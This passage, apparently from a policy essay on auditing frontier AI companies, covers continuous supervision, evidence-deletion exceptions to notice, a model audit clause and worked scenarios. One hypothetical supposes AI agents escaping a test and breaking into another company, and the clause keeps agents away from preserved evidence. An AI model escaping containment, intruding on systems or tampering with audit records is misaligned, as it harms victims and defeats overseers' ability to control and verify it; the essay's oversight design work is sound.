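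Continuous access has the most supporters. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, wants people from independent organisations to work permanently inside AI companies, where they would read internal messages and logs and could ask to speak to executives. ARI proposes a standing government team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The draft superintelligence treaty would put American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations.

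*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, explains how this works in banking. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They read daily and weekly reports, met managers regularly and made unscheduled inquiries. The essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. Six such teams would need 90 to 120 people. That is more than twice the 40 people working on AI safety at the EU's AI Office in June, but employing them would cost little compared with what these companies spend.

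The essay argues that AI supervisors probably wouldn't need desks at the company, since bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely. It acknowledges two weaknesses, that staff can still talk privately in person and that supervisors depend on the company to select and organise information for them, but argues that evasion is an even bigger problem under every other approach. It also acknowledges that supervision makes capture worse, because supervisors who spend years with a company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there.

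Leicht thinks capture is more dangerous now, while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in. Evaluators with a government mandate would have less need to be friendly. Rotating them would help, but Leicht still calls capture an open problem. Leicht also prefers private evaluators to officials because they put some distance between the government and the company. But if the White House tells a company to admit evaluators and then tells the evaluators what to find out, a court could treat them as government agents under *Skinner*.

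Even so, continuous access helps only where auditors can open records without asking, and only at sites the company has declared.

### Suspicion that depends on the records

An exception for the destruction of evidence is circular for many auditors. To skip notice, they need specific facts suggesting that someone will delete records, but those facts are often in the records, which auditors can see only after giving notice.

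Suppose that in 5 of every 100 audits someone would delete logs if warned, and that in one of those five an employee tips off the auditors. If the auditors can skip notice only when they have reasonable suspicion, they arrive unannounced in that one case and warn the other four. If they also make a random fifth of the remaining visits unannounced, they will on average surprise 0.8 of those four, for a total of 1.8 out of 5, but they will also surprise 19 companies that would not have deleted anything. Most of the deletions would still happen. An automatic copy of the logs, made before anyone at the company hears about the audit, would protect the evidence in all five cases.

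Auditors can also look for facts outside the company. A victim's logs, an electricity bill or an incident report may contradict what a developer has said. Whistleblowers are probably the best source on deletion, because they may know what a manager has told the team to do. The draft treaty would protect them from retaliation and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation. ARI also proposes that a regulator look more closely when two examiners reach markedly different conclusions about the same developer.

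Selecting inspection targets by neutral criteria avoids the need for suspicion, and American courts already accept this approach for workplace warrants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a technical version in which an authority sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. Each challenge works like a small unannounced inspection, though it cannot detect deleted logs.

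### A model clause

An audit contract could deal with notice like this. The time limits are illustrative.

1. On arrival, the auditors show identification, their authority and a list of what they want to examine. The developer keeps someone on duty who can give them access within one hour.
2. The auditors give seven days' notice before inspecting the hardware of a training cluster.
3. The auditors may make a locked copy of the listed logs as soon as they give notice. They give two working days' notice before reading it.
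4. The auditors may take a digital fingerprint of the model weights as soon as they give notice. They give five working days' notice before testing the weights themselves.
5. From the moment of notice, or from when the developer learns of a serious incident if that is earlier, the developer preserves the listed records and weights, suspends automatic deletion and records every change to its safeguards. It keeps its AI agents away from the preserved material. It may make urgent repairs after saving a copy.
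6. An independent arbitrator may authorise access without notice if specific facts give reasonable suspicion that someone will delete or alter evidence, or if the developer comes up in a random draw. The arbitrator hears only the auditors, decides within 24 hours and gives the developer written reasons once the evidence is secure. The reasons do not identify any whistleblower.
7. If the developer cannot explain missing records, the auditors draw an adverse inference, say so in their report and may end the audit. If the auditors break these terms, they compensate the developer but may keep evidence within the scope of the audit. The arbitrator settles disputes within ten days.

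The clause separates hardware, logs and weights because they carry different risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that wider access to weights could lead to catastrophic misuse or threaten national security. It says that showing auditors how the company is organised poses little security risk, so auditors could get organisation charts without giving notice. A week's notice is tolerable for the cluster if someone watches the chips in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that existing fences and cameras are probably enough if both sides can monitor them.

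Brundage and colleagues also want independent mediators to resolve disputes over access quickly. Whoever resolves them should not depend on the developer for future work, and ARI's plan to pay private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator could be adapted for this. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues for written reasons in a different setting, government decisions about AI models, because a developer can't challenge a decision it doesn't understand. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar safeguard for emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce issues one without notice, the developer must promptly get a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

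Unlike a statute, a contract cannot make a tip-off a crime, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual payment meant to punish rather than compensate. An adverse report may therefore be the auditors' strongest sanction. If a government agency used the clause, a judge would probably have to replace the arbitrator.

### A routine audit under the clause

Suppose auditors tell the duty engineer that the annual audit has begun, then take a fingerprint of the weights and start copying the logs. Copying 500 terabytes at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 14 hours, and someone could delete the last files before the system reached them. The engineer should therefore first take a read-only snapshot of the logs, which many storage systems can do in seconds.

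The auditors start reading on Wednesday, then test the weights and inspect the chips the following Monday. The developer has had time to find the right staff, and nobody has had to suspect it of wrongdoing. If it switched on a neglected safeguard on Monday afternoon, the record of changes should show that.

The clause works less well if the safeguard was off for months and someone guessed when the annual audit would start and switched it on the week before. The auditors would need older configuration logs to notice. Varying the audit date would make the start harder to guess, as would the random draw.

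### An incident with signs of deletion

Suppose that AI agents escape from a test and break into another company. The victim gives the auditors logs showing 40 connections from the developer's network, but the developer's account lists only 31. The difference could be innocent, since the two systems may count connections differently. Then an employee reports that a manager has told the team to "clean up" before anyone asks questions.

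The auditors take both facts to the arbitrator on Friday evening. Together the facts should amount to reasonable suspicion, and the arbitrator authorises access without notice. On Saturday morning the auditors contact the duty engineer and freeze the logs at every data centre at once. They find that entries for nine connections are missing.

The developer says that an engineer wiped a server while repairing it on Wednesday, two days before the auditors applied. If the duty to preserve records began only with notice, the developer would not have broken the clause. But the duty also begins when the developer learns of a serious incident, so the engineer should have saved a copy first. The same wording might have preserved the first message board at OpenAI.

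The arbitrator then has to decide whether the wipe was careless or deliberate. The employee's report supports one answer, and a repair ticket from Tuesday might support the other. Either way, the nine entries are gone from the developer's records, so the auditors have to rely on the victim's copy.

If the duty engineer had refused to let them in on Saturday, the auditors could not have forced their way in. They could have reported the refusal and treated it as evidence against the company, but someone could have gone on deleting logs while they wrote the report. Only a copy already held outside the company would have preserved the deleted logs.
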